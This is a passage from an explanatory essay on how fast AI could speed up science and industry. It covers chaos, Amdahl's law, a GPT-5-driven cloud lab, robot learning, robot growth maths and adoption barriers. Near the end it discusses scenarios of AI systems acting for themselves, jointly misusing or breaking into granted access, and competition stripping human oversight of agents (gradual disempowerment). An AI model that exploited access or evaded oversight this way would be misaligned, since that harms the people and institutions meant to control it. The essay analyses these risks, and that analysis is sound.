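days. If $d$ is two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately adds about 20 days to the forecast. Another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement. Heat and quantum effects also set a minimum for the starting error, however good the instruments are.

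Better simulation doesn't remove the problem, and it can take a great deal of computation. Heninger and Johnson argue that if single neurons behave chaotically, a simplified model of each neuron may not be good enough to simulate a brain, and the simulation may have to include individual proteins or even atoms. They think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they leave open how much of the brain is chaotic.

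Yudkowsky's optimism in *That Alien Message* about finding the rules that govern a system seems reasonable when the rules are simple and the data are clean. But Heninger and Johnson are right about the limits of forecasting particular events in a chaotic system. Even a mind that had worked out the laws of air from three satellite pictures couldn't predict which days next spring will be cloudy.

But chaos limits plans less than it limits forecasts. The astronomers who observed the 1919 eclipse sent a second team to Brazil, so they didn't need to predict the weather on Príncipe. Heninger and Johnson agree that statistics are often predictable even when single events aren't, so a planner can also choose a place that usually has clear skies in May.

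Many laboratory experiments are repeatable, so chaos doesn't limit prediction as it does with clouds. A biochemist who mixes the same ingredients twice, for example, usually gets similar results. But nobody can calculate those results from physics, as astronomers can with eclipses, because too many molecules interact and too many facts about them are unknown. AI can learn to predict such results when enough similar experiments exist. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, now saves many researchers months of work, and it learned from shapes that experimenters had measured over decades.

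### Marginal returns to intelligence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), applies an idea from economics to this question. The marginal return to an input is how much extra output you get from a little more of it, with everything else unchanged. An air force that is out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that limit the answer:

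- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at their own pace;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where clever theorists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them;
- complexity and chaos;
- constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- physical laws.

Amodei thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces an experiment on animals. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses they would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that they could compress 100 years into one, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them some "irreducible" number of times to learn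 what nobody can deduce.

His best evidence that a lack of intelligence holds biology back is CRISPR, a gene-editing method. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for general gene editing. This is a good example of people missing something in data they already had. But in hindsight we notice the overlooked idea that worked and forget the ones that looked equally promising and failed in the laboratory. A smarter researcher would have thought of using CRISPR sooner, but would still have had to test it along with the other promising ideas.

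A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of the essay *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stop slightly above the best humans. Amodei does expect AI to build better AI, but he thinks diminishing returns will make this matter less than people imagine. The strength of the objection depends on how much an AI gains from being much smarter. Where a very good reasoner needs ten rounds of experiments, Amodei's estimate is too cautious if a far better one needs only two, but not far off if it needs eight.

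### When more intelligence stops helping

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu put the same idea into an economic model in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They use *intelligence saturation* to mean that extra intelligence helps less and less when physical means are fixed. Kording's plain-language version, *Intelligence saturation*, gives the example of an infinitely clever baseball player, who still couldn't reach every ball because arms only move so fast.

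How soon intelligence saturates depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. If intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, producers will use more of it, and the elasticity $\sigma$ is roughly the percentage by which the ratio of intelligence to physical work rises. In Kording and Marinescu's model, physical input $P$ and intelligence $I$ together produce output

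$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where $\tau$ is the weight on the physical input. When $\sigma$ is below 1, output can't rise beyond a ceiling however much intelligence there is. When $\sigma$ is above 1, there is no ceiling. With equal weights, and both inputs starting at 1, output grows like this:

| Intelligence multiplied by | Output if $\sigma = 0.6$ | Output if $\sigma = 2$ |
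|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 30 |
| Any amount | Never above 2.8 | No ceiling |

Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, a number borrowed from studies of machines and workers in American manufacturing. Nobody has measured it for intelligence and physical work, and Kording says somebody should. They also cite a finding that research productivity falls by 8% to 10% a year even as the number of researchers rises. That suggests diminishing returns to more researchers, but adding a thousand researchers of ordinary ability isn't the same as adding one who is much better.

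The ceiling also assumes that $P$, the physical input, stays fixed. One of Kording's readers objected that robots may be limited mainly by a lack of intelligence, in which case smarter AI would increase $P$ too.

### Amdahl's law

For a single project, there is a simpler calculation. The computer designer Gene Amdahl published the reasoning behind it in 1967, to show how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share $a$ of a project's time is waiting for physical results and the rest is thinking, then thinking $s$ times faster speeds up the whole project by

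$$S = \frac{1}{a + \dfrac{1-a}{s}}.$$

Consider a ten-month project with three months of waiting for experiments and seven months of thinking. With thinking 100 times faster, the seven months shrink to about two days, but the three months remain:

$$S = \frac{1}{0.3 + 0.007} \approx 3.3.$$

Even infinitely fast thinking would give barely more than this. But if the reasoner also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only half of them, then

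$$S = \frac{1}{0.15 + 0.007} \approx 6.4.$$

Once thinking is fast, choosing better experiments helps far more than thinking faster still. (Amdahl's law is Kording and Marinescu's formula with $\rho = -1$, which makes $\sigma$ equal to 0.5. Their borrowed 0.6 therefore describes an economy only slightly more flexible than a project whose stages can't overlap.)

The steps in real projects overlap. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out that the time a project takes depends on its longest chain of dependent steps. If the analysis is finished before the cells have grown, faster analysis saves no time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses Gustafson's law, a response to Amdahl's law that suggests doing more work in the same time instead of the same work in less time. A team with spare reasoning capacity and enough laboratory space could run ten projects in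 parallel, each still taking about three months.

Some of the three months of laboratory work may be handling, which robots could speed up. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate from published cases that current AI could roughly double the speed of biomedical research. They think future AI could make physical tasks up to 25 times faster and mental tasks up to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the project would go about 53 times faster if robots could speed up all three months of laboratory work. If cells need two of those months to grow and only one month is handling, the project would go 4.7 times faster. The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and carrying out experiments.

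### GPT-5 in a rented laboratory

In closed-loop experimentation, an AI system chooses experiments, receives the results and chooses the next ones. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a *cloud laboratory* in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, and robots carry them out. An AI agent with a customer's account can therefore run the experiments the robots are able to do without handling any equipment itself.

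The task was to make a protein more cheaply, using machinery extracted from cells instead of growing living cells. This machinery is mixed with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. Twenty ingredients at three amounts each would already allow about 3.5 billion mixtures, so nobody can try them all.

GPT-5 designed 78 different mixtures for each plate of small wells, with four copies of each mixture. A program checked that the robots could make them. The robots then mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each mixture glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next batch.

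The experiment tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, in six rounds over six months. The cost of a gram of protein fell to $422, 40% below the $698 of the best published recipe, and the yield per litre was 27% higher. The cost and yield figures come from follow-up tests in small tubes, some of which people ran by hand.

The first round was a small test of reasoning without new observations, because GPT-5 had only its training to rely on. The best mixtures from that round cost more per gram than the best from any later round. But before GPT-5 had seen the paper with the record recipe, its reasoning led it to suggest several of the ingredients that had made that recipe cheap.

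People did a good deal of the remaining work. According to Smith and colleagues, Ginkgo's staff:

- wrote all the robots' protocols, and prepared and loaded the ingredients;
- adjusted the stock solutions when copies of the same mixture gave very different results;
- bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested;
- improved the DNA and the cell extract after the third round.

The cost then fell sharply in the fourth round, but by then GPT-5 had also received internet access, data analysis tools and the paper with the record recipe, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from its choice of experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also acknowledges that the results cover only one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it clearly produced only six of them.

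Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws, one of them because GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong and filled every well with nothing but two sugars.

The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, while a mixture needed only about 20 hours to react. Even if the plates had to run one after another, reaction time probably wasn't the main constraint. Machine time, supplies and the staff's own improvements seem more likely to have held up the work, and more money could shorten all of these delays. The laboratory also served other customers, and some mixtures waited up to 30 hours when it was busy.

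Speed gains at other automated laboratories vary widely. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a robotic system that made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, or about 1.7 times as fast. Another system handled 16 samples at once and did 688 experiments in eight days, around 40 times faster than a person's estimated pace. In a protein engineering project, automated work took six months, including shipping delays, instead of six to twelve. Its researchers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

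### Side by side or one after another

The 40-fold gain came largely from doing many experiments at once, which isn't always possible. Suppose a glue fails above some unknown temperature, there are 1,000 possible values, and each test takes a week. With $m$ tests running at the same time, each round divides the remaining range into $m+1$ parts, so $r$ rounds can distinguish

$$(m+1)^r$$

values. Testing one temperature at a time takes ten weeks and ten tests. Testing 31 at a time takes two weeks and 62 tests, and testing 999 at once takes a single week. A laboratory with enough ovens can therefore buy time with extra tests, while a small group with one oven has to wait.

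Reasoning can also save rounds of testing. If a chemist's theory narrows the temperature to 1/32 of the range, one round of 31 tests is enough.

A laboratory can also save time by running extra experiments in parallel when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose there are five experiments in sequence, and each has three possible results that call for different follow-ups. Running every possible follow-up at the start would take $1+3+9+27+81 = 121$ experiments instead of five. With a reasoner that predicts each result with 90% accuracy, the laboratory could run only the five experiments it expects to need, all at once. The first four predictions determine the follow-ups, and all four would be right about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). If one is wrong, the laboratory has to replace only the experiments after that point.

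Amodei says many of the discoveries biology needs don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel. This would help the field as a whole more than it would help any single project.

Guessing ahead doesn't work when an experiment needs the physical product of the previous one. A tomato breeder can't grow the second generation until the first has produced seeds. If each generation takes four months and a new variety takes six generations, the work takes two years, however many plants the breeder grows at a time. A better reasoner might use DNA to choose the parents and finish in four generations, which would still take 16 months.

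## Robots and the growth of physical capacity

The robots that ran GPT-5's experiments handled plates of one standard size in fixed positions. Most physical work is less orderly. A robot that makes beds has to cope with a different bed, duvet and doorway in every home, and the cloth changes shape as soon as the robot pulls it.

### Why handling things is hard for machines

A two-millimetre error is harmless when a robot arm is moving through empty air, but it jams the plug or bends a pin when the arm is pushing a plug into a socket. Because small position errors produce large forces on contact, and an object can slip in a fraction of a second, the robot has to keep correcting its grip.

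People do much of their handling of objects by touch. A robot with a camera in its head often can't see what it is holding because its fingers block the view. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, therefore put cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips of its latest model, as *Introducing Helix 02* describes.

Coping with unfamiliar conditions is probably a bigger problem for robots than dexterity. The robotics company Physical Intelligence argues in *π0.5* (2025) that robots can already do acrobatics and fold laundry, but struggle to do even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects.

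More training data would help with variety, but there isn't much of it. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept comparable records of how hands move. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company tried to buy such data and found that no vendor could supply enough volume or variety. It now pays people to film their own chores. Aleksandr Levi reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that more than 86,000 people take part each week and that 35 minutes of new video arrive every second. That is about four hours a week per person.

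### How a robot model learns and moves

Most current robot models descend from RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to output robot movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph stood on the counter. It did so, although its robot training had never included her. The model had learned to recognize her from internet data and to push a can from robot data.

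Developers now train such models on a mixture of data:

- **Teleoperation.** A person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the images and joint movements. This is the most useful data and the slowest to collect, since an hour of it takes at least an hour of somebody's time.
- **Video of people.** This is much cheaper, but it doesn't record forces, and human hands aren't robot hands. Physical Intelligence found that a model learns more from human video if it has already trained on a wide variety of robot data.
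- **Simulation.** Figure trained the part of its system that controls balance and movement in more than 200,000 simulated settings at once. If they run at normal speed, an hour gives about 23 years of experience. The settings vary at random so that the skill survives the move to a real robot.
- **Practice.** The robot attempts tasks by itself, and developers keep the failures as well as the successes.

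Failures are useful only if the model can distinguish them from successes. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence labels each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. Without labels, the model would tend to average the different ways of doing a task, which can be worse than any of them. For example, averaging a path to the left of a cup with a path to the right gives a path through the cup. The labels also let a user ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

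In training, the model receives recent camera images and joint positions $o$, along with a context $C$ that holds the instruction and the labels. It has to produce the next short stretch of movement, $a$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right],$$

which means making the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot had seen and what somebody had asked for. Apart from the labels and the images, this is how a language model learns to predict the next word.

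When a user tells the robot to clean the kitchen, one model picks the next step, such as opening the fridge door. Another generates a picture of what the cameras should show a moment later, since "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle. The main model combines this picture with the live images and outputs a short sequence of joint movements. The robot carries out some of them, takes new images and repeats the process. For speed, Figure's *Helix* uses a slower model to set goals and a faster one to send 200 commands a second.

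A person can also talk the robot through a new job. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and such coaching can then be used to train the model that picks the steps. The same model folded a T-shirt with a robot that had never folded laundry, about as well as expert human operators did on their first try with that robot. But most commercial users must still supply examples of their own task. When Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, described a service in which developers upload data and train a version for each application.

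### Language models in charge of a robot

A robot can fail because it moves badly or because it decides badly. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, 2025) tested the decisions separately by using a small wheeled robot with no arms, so that a language model needed only commands such as "drive" and "rotate". Six models each attempted six butter-delivery tasks five times, and three people tried the same tasks through a web page.

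People succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 40% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model detected that the customer had moved from the place marked on the map. Models also rarely waited for the customer to take the butter, and Grok 4 left for its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for robots scored only 27%. Thirty trials per model are too few to rank the models, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

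In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much a language model helps people use a robot. It gave two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, a day to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The other team believed some wrong advice online, gave up on the easiest connection method and eventually needed a hint. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

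With only two teams, one unusually good programmer could account for much of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool.

Ten months later, Anthropic published a second phase with no human team. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) connected Claude Opus 4.7 to the robot dog, approved its commands and otherwise did not intervene. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

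But Opus 4.7 couldn't fetch the ball either. It moved the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball in roughly the right direction. It couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People with a hand-held controller could do this after some practice, because they saw the ball drift and adjusted. So the model improved enormously at reading documentation and writing code for robots, and much less at tasks that depend on physical contact. Ilie and colleagues think a current model could probably fetch the ball with more time and better supporting software, since an experienced colleague had already programmed the robot to do it.

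### Demonstrations and measured reliability

A video of a robot folding one towel isn't enough to show that it could do the laundry. We also need to know how many attempts it made, whether it had seen the room before, and whether anybody helped. Help isn't always visible, because it can be remote. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that owners of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

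In September 2026, Figure published a test in which robots running its Helix 2.5 model tried to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never entered. The model had learned these three chores elsewhere, with different objects. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task within a time limit and without any human intervention for safety.

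The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, while an otherwise identical model that wasn't trained on human video succeeded in about 9%. That is a large improvement, and human video is fairly cheap to collect. However, the results are the company's own, and according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, nobody has independently reviewed them.

NOWnews's *免特訓直接上工* (2026) gives success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. A house that wanted all three chores done would get them on about one day in six, if the failures are independent. The toy result is more impressive than it looks, because the robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys. If it handles each of 14 toys successfully with probability $p$, then

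$$p^{14} = 0.40, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.94.$$

Robots nearly always succeed at picking up a single toy. Most of the remaining improvement could come from robots noticing when they drop a toy and going back for it.

Success rates in laboratory tabletop tests vary just as much, so a single figure for "robots" would mean very little. *X-World* (2026) reports 98 successes in 120 trials for its own model, compared with 54 for π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model from 2025. Researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own model, so such comparisons tend to favour it. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several models on a cheap robot arm. The models moved a pen successfully 70% to 95% of the time but sorted objects by colour at most 10% of the time.

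Factories are easier for robots to work in because the owner can arrange them around the machine. According to BMW, as reported by Market Business News, a Figure robot at the carmaker's South Carolina plant moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours in 2025, or about 72 an hour. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's mobile network for the pilot. The total is evidence of the robot's endurance, but to compare the robot with a human worker, we would also need to know how often it failed and how often someone stepped in.

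### How many robots there are

Factories had five million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Most of these machines do fixed jobs such as welding and are very different from the robots in Figure's test.

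Humanoid robots are still rare. Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026) cites another report by the federation that counts about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Buyers used some of them only to collect training data. Carmakers that test humanoids typically have fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts that makers could deliver about 90,000 in 2026 and that the number will reach 1.2 million by 2030.

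Forecasts by robot makers and banks deserve some suspicion, because both gain from enthusiasm. Even Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing the humanoid Optimus, has said that nearly all its parts are new and have no supply chain yet. NOWnews reports that Figure charges businesses $89,000 per robot, with a minimum order of ten, and that its price of less than $20,000 for a home version is still a target.

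### The industrial explosion

Robots could multiply much faster if they built other robots. Hadshar and Davidson's *The industrial explosion* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes the phases in which this might happen once AI can do all the thinking that physical industry requires. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the same phases in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

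The growth of physical capacity begins with AI directing human workers. Luna and Mona already do this on a tiny scale, and agents can hire strangers for errands. An AI could give a technician with a camera and an earpiece an expert diagnosis of every fault, which would bring average workers closer to the best ones. How much output this adds depends on how much more the best workers produce than average ones. If output per worker follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, a worker who just makes the top 1% produces only 1.7 times the average. David Manheim, quoted by a reader of the essay, objects that real workers differ far more than a normal curve implies, so the gain could be much larger. His objection seems right for jobs such as diagnosing a broken machine, but less convincing for carrying bricks or for work where the best people rely on a feel that nobody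 can convey in spoken instructions.

Robots then replace the workers. At first this only saves wages, and people still mine the ore and build the factories. The growth changes character when robots do those jobs too, because every new robot adds to the workforce that makes the next ones. If the number of robots starts at $N_0$ and doubles every $d$ years, then after $t$ years it is

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

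Roughly 100,000 humanoid robots are forecast to be delivered in 2026. Growing from that number to 100 million robots would be a thousandfold increase, which takes about ten doublings ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$).

| Time per doubling | Time from 100,000 to 100 million |
|---|---|
| 8 years, the pace of industrial robots in 2025 | 80 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks |

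In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder estimates a doubling time of about a year. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast all the industries together could expand if labour were free. This method is better than counting robots because it includes the steel, electricity and machine tools that robots need.

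The weekly figure belongs to a much more speculative phase, in which machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for such speeds and the limits that natural resources would set. The main evidence for them is that some organisms copy themselves very quickly. This is weak evidence about machines that need computer chips, because organisms don't need chips and grow from a few common ingredients. A reader of Hadshar and Davidson's essay fairly objected that the essay treats biology as an upper limit on speed, although nothing guarantees that evolution found the fastest design.

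### What could slow the doublings

A shortage of bulk materials wouldn't stop the first ten doublings. At 70 kilograms each, 100 million robots weigh 7 million tonnes, less than half a percent of the steel the world makes in a year. Binder also argues that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier. A shortage of strong magnets for the motors is more likely, because the world makes far less of them than steel and new mines take years to open.

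Running the robots wouldn't take much energy either. If each uses 500 watts on average, 100 million need 50 gigawatts, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. After ten more doublings they would need around 14 times all the electricity the world now generates. The growth would have to slow at some point, but by then it would already have transformed the economy. (These sums leave out the factories and the data centres, which might well use more than the robots do.)

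Construction takes time as well. Suppose the machines in operation can produce new machines worth a fraction $a$ of their own value each year, and each new factory takes $L$ years to start working. The growth rate $g$ then satisfies

$$g = a\,e^{-gL}.$$

With no delay, $a = 0.69$ gives one doubling a year. A delay of one year stretches each doubling to about 19 months, and the ten doublings to nearly 16 years. Builders who expected fast growth would put up cheap factories quickly, even if they wore out soon, which would recover some of the lost growth. But some new production would then go to replacing worn-out equipment. In 2025, roughly three in ten new industrial robots only replaced old ones going out of use.

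AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* predicts that AI will expand production enormously through a complex network of specialised machines, rather than through humanoids replacing people on the factory floor, as is usually imagined. A specialised machine can grind ball bearings far faster than any humanoid with a file. So the number of humanoids matters less than whether the bearing plants, motor plants and mines all expand together, since a shortage in any one of them delays the rest.

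The likeliest shortage is in computing hardware. Advanced chips need extremely pure chemicals, thousands of suppliers and printing machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells. Suppose robots can make everything in a robot except its computer, and human-run plants can supply 200,000 computers in the first year and 20% more each year after that. Over $n$ years they supply

$$200{,}000 \times \frac{1.2^n - 1}{0.2}$$

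computers, which takes about 25 years to reach 100 million. Making the rest of the robot faster wouldn't shorten this at all, for the same reason that faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment in Amdahl's law.

The 20% is an assumption, and it would be too low if robots became very profitable, because investors would pay for more plants and AI could advise the people who build them. The supply might then double every two years, and reaching 100 million computers would take about 15 years. For the supply to double every year, robots would also have to work inside the chip industry, where the tasks are far more exacting than picking up toys.

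## Permission, trust and the speed of adoption

Even with enough computers and robots, somebody has to let the machines do the work. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to read chest X-rays and send the results straight to patients. A regulator must first approve the agent as a medical device. The hospital's lawyers will ask who pays if the agent misses a tumour, and its purchasing department will want competing bids and a security review. Radiologists have professional rules about who may sign a report, and some radiologists won't trust the agent even if the rules allow it to sign.

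The hospital might do all this and still gain little. If patients wait three weeks to see a specialist after a scan, getting the report in two minutes instead of two days hardly helps them until the hospital reorganises its clinics.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to the magazine Prospect. Licensing rules and legal liability may explain part of the increase. Doctors may also order more scans when reading them gets faster, so the increase isn't a reliable measure of institutional resistance.

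### Why adoption might take decades

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor built a general account of AI around such delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, such as language models, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. Adoption includes changes to organisations, laws and habits, which often require many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but expect its transformative effects to take decades.

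In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if the models keep improving rapidly. Many readers had thought they were predicting that the models would stop improving. Because their argument doesn't depend on that, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

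They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not use it for anything important. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users used them on a given day. In a survey, most American doctors said they use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

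The most disputed part of the argument concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think it wouldn't produce superintelligence, because a better design can't remove the many limits on an AI system's power that lie outside the system. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise says the framework holds unless a discontinuity of this kind occurs, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

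The concession is sensible because some external limits are other people's decisions, and a more capable system might be better at changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and raised more for charity than professional canvassers. These results come close to refuting the prediction but don't, since neither changing an opinion nor giving to Save the Children is clearly against a person's interests. A hospital board, which has lawyers to advise it, also takes longer to persuade than a stranger in a text chat.

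### What the adoption figures measure

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 80% in almost ten years. If it followed an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of new technologies often does, it would take about seven. Both are rough estimates from two data points, and the survey presumably counts a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised itself around agents. The deeper changes could therefore take decades, but the survey is too crude to rule out something faster.

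Programming is a better test of what happens after people adopt AI, because programmers adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Amdahl's law gives a similar result if coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, takes up 36% of the work of a release, and nothing else changes:

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3.$$

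The other 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and getting approval. This is one possible explanation, since some of the extra code may have been worthless. But it would also explain why programmers can feel that AI has transformed their work while their customers notice little.

### A single user is not the average

These averages help economists understand how fast most organisations change. To judge the risk from one determined person, however, we need to know how soon the first person could use a new capability. For that purpose, even a share below 1% matters, because 1% of several hundred million users is several million people.

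Suppose 1,000 organisations would each wait ten years on average before using some new capability, and each is equally likely to start on any given day. The expected wait until the first one starts is

$$\frac{10\ \text{years}}{1{,}000} \approx 3.7\ \text{days}.$$

Adoption can therefore be slow on average even if somebody starts almost immediately. But a check that everyone must pass first delays the earliest users too. For example, if nobody can act without a licence that takes a year to get, even the first user is delayed by a year.

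Slow adoption by firms offers little protection against a person planning harm, who doesn't have to go through procurement or reorganise a workplace before using an agent. An agent acting for itself faces more resistance because it needs accounts and has no legal standing of its own, but it can look for a single company that will accept it. Average adoption matters much more for the risk that many AI systems might act together, because they could misuse only the access that organisations had given them, unless they broke in. Today, most hospitals and power companies have given them little access.

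Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI systems without first solving the problem of giving those systems the right goals. This safety argument doesn't depend on slow adoption. They say it largely doesn't overlap with their economic argument, and that a reader can accept one without the other.

### How competition removes barriers

If organisations gain by giving AI systems access, they may remove the barriers without any effort by the AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies this way even if no AI system seeks power.

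One argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. Coffee is easy to buy because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their labour. Governments need citizens who earn and pay taxes. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that grow rich from AI can also use their money to influence the rules.

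Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to give work to AI with less human oversight, because firms that insist on close oversight would be slower and more expensive than firms that don't. Employers also face minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes when they hire people, but few equivalent costs when they use AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes it harder to return the work to humans.

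The pressure is easy to see in a single business. Take an insurer that pays people $40 to check each claim, while a rival lets an agent settle claims for $2. Suppose a wrong decision costs either company $3,000, people get 0.2% of claims wrong, and the agent gets 1% wrong. The cost per claim is then

$$40 + 0.002 \times 3{,}000 = \$46 \quad\text{with people, and}\quad 2 + 0.01 \times 3{,}000 = \$32 \quad\text{with the agent.}$$

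The first insurer has to copy its rival or lose customers. If courts raised the cost of a wrong decision to $6,000, each claim would cost $52 with human checkers and $62 without them, so the checkers would keep their jobs. But a better model that got only 0.3% of claims wrong would lower the agent's cost to $20 per claim, even if each error cost $6,000.

Liability gives companies a reason to keep people checking an agent's work only while its mistakes are expensive. After that, removing the checkers may even be good for customers. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, each such decision leaves people with slightly less income and influence, no insurer counts that loss, and nobody is responsible for the total.

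This may not continue to the end. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control, and that more and more of their work will consist of controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that such control may fail, because AI systems will probably do too much, too fast, for people to oversee. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A bad accident or a political backlash could interrupt it, and voters would still have most of their power in the early stages.

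Competition also pushes some institutions to adopt new technology much more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost. It has no rival that could take its customers. Insurers and software companies would probably hand over authority to AI agents long before courts or regulators did. This makes the two accounts less opposed than they look, because the slow institutions include the ones that would have to write new rules for the fast ones.

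### Identity checks and DNA orders

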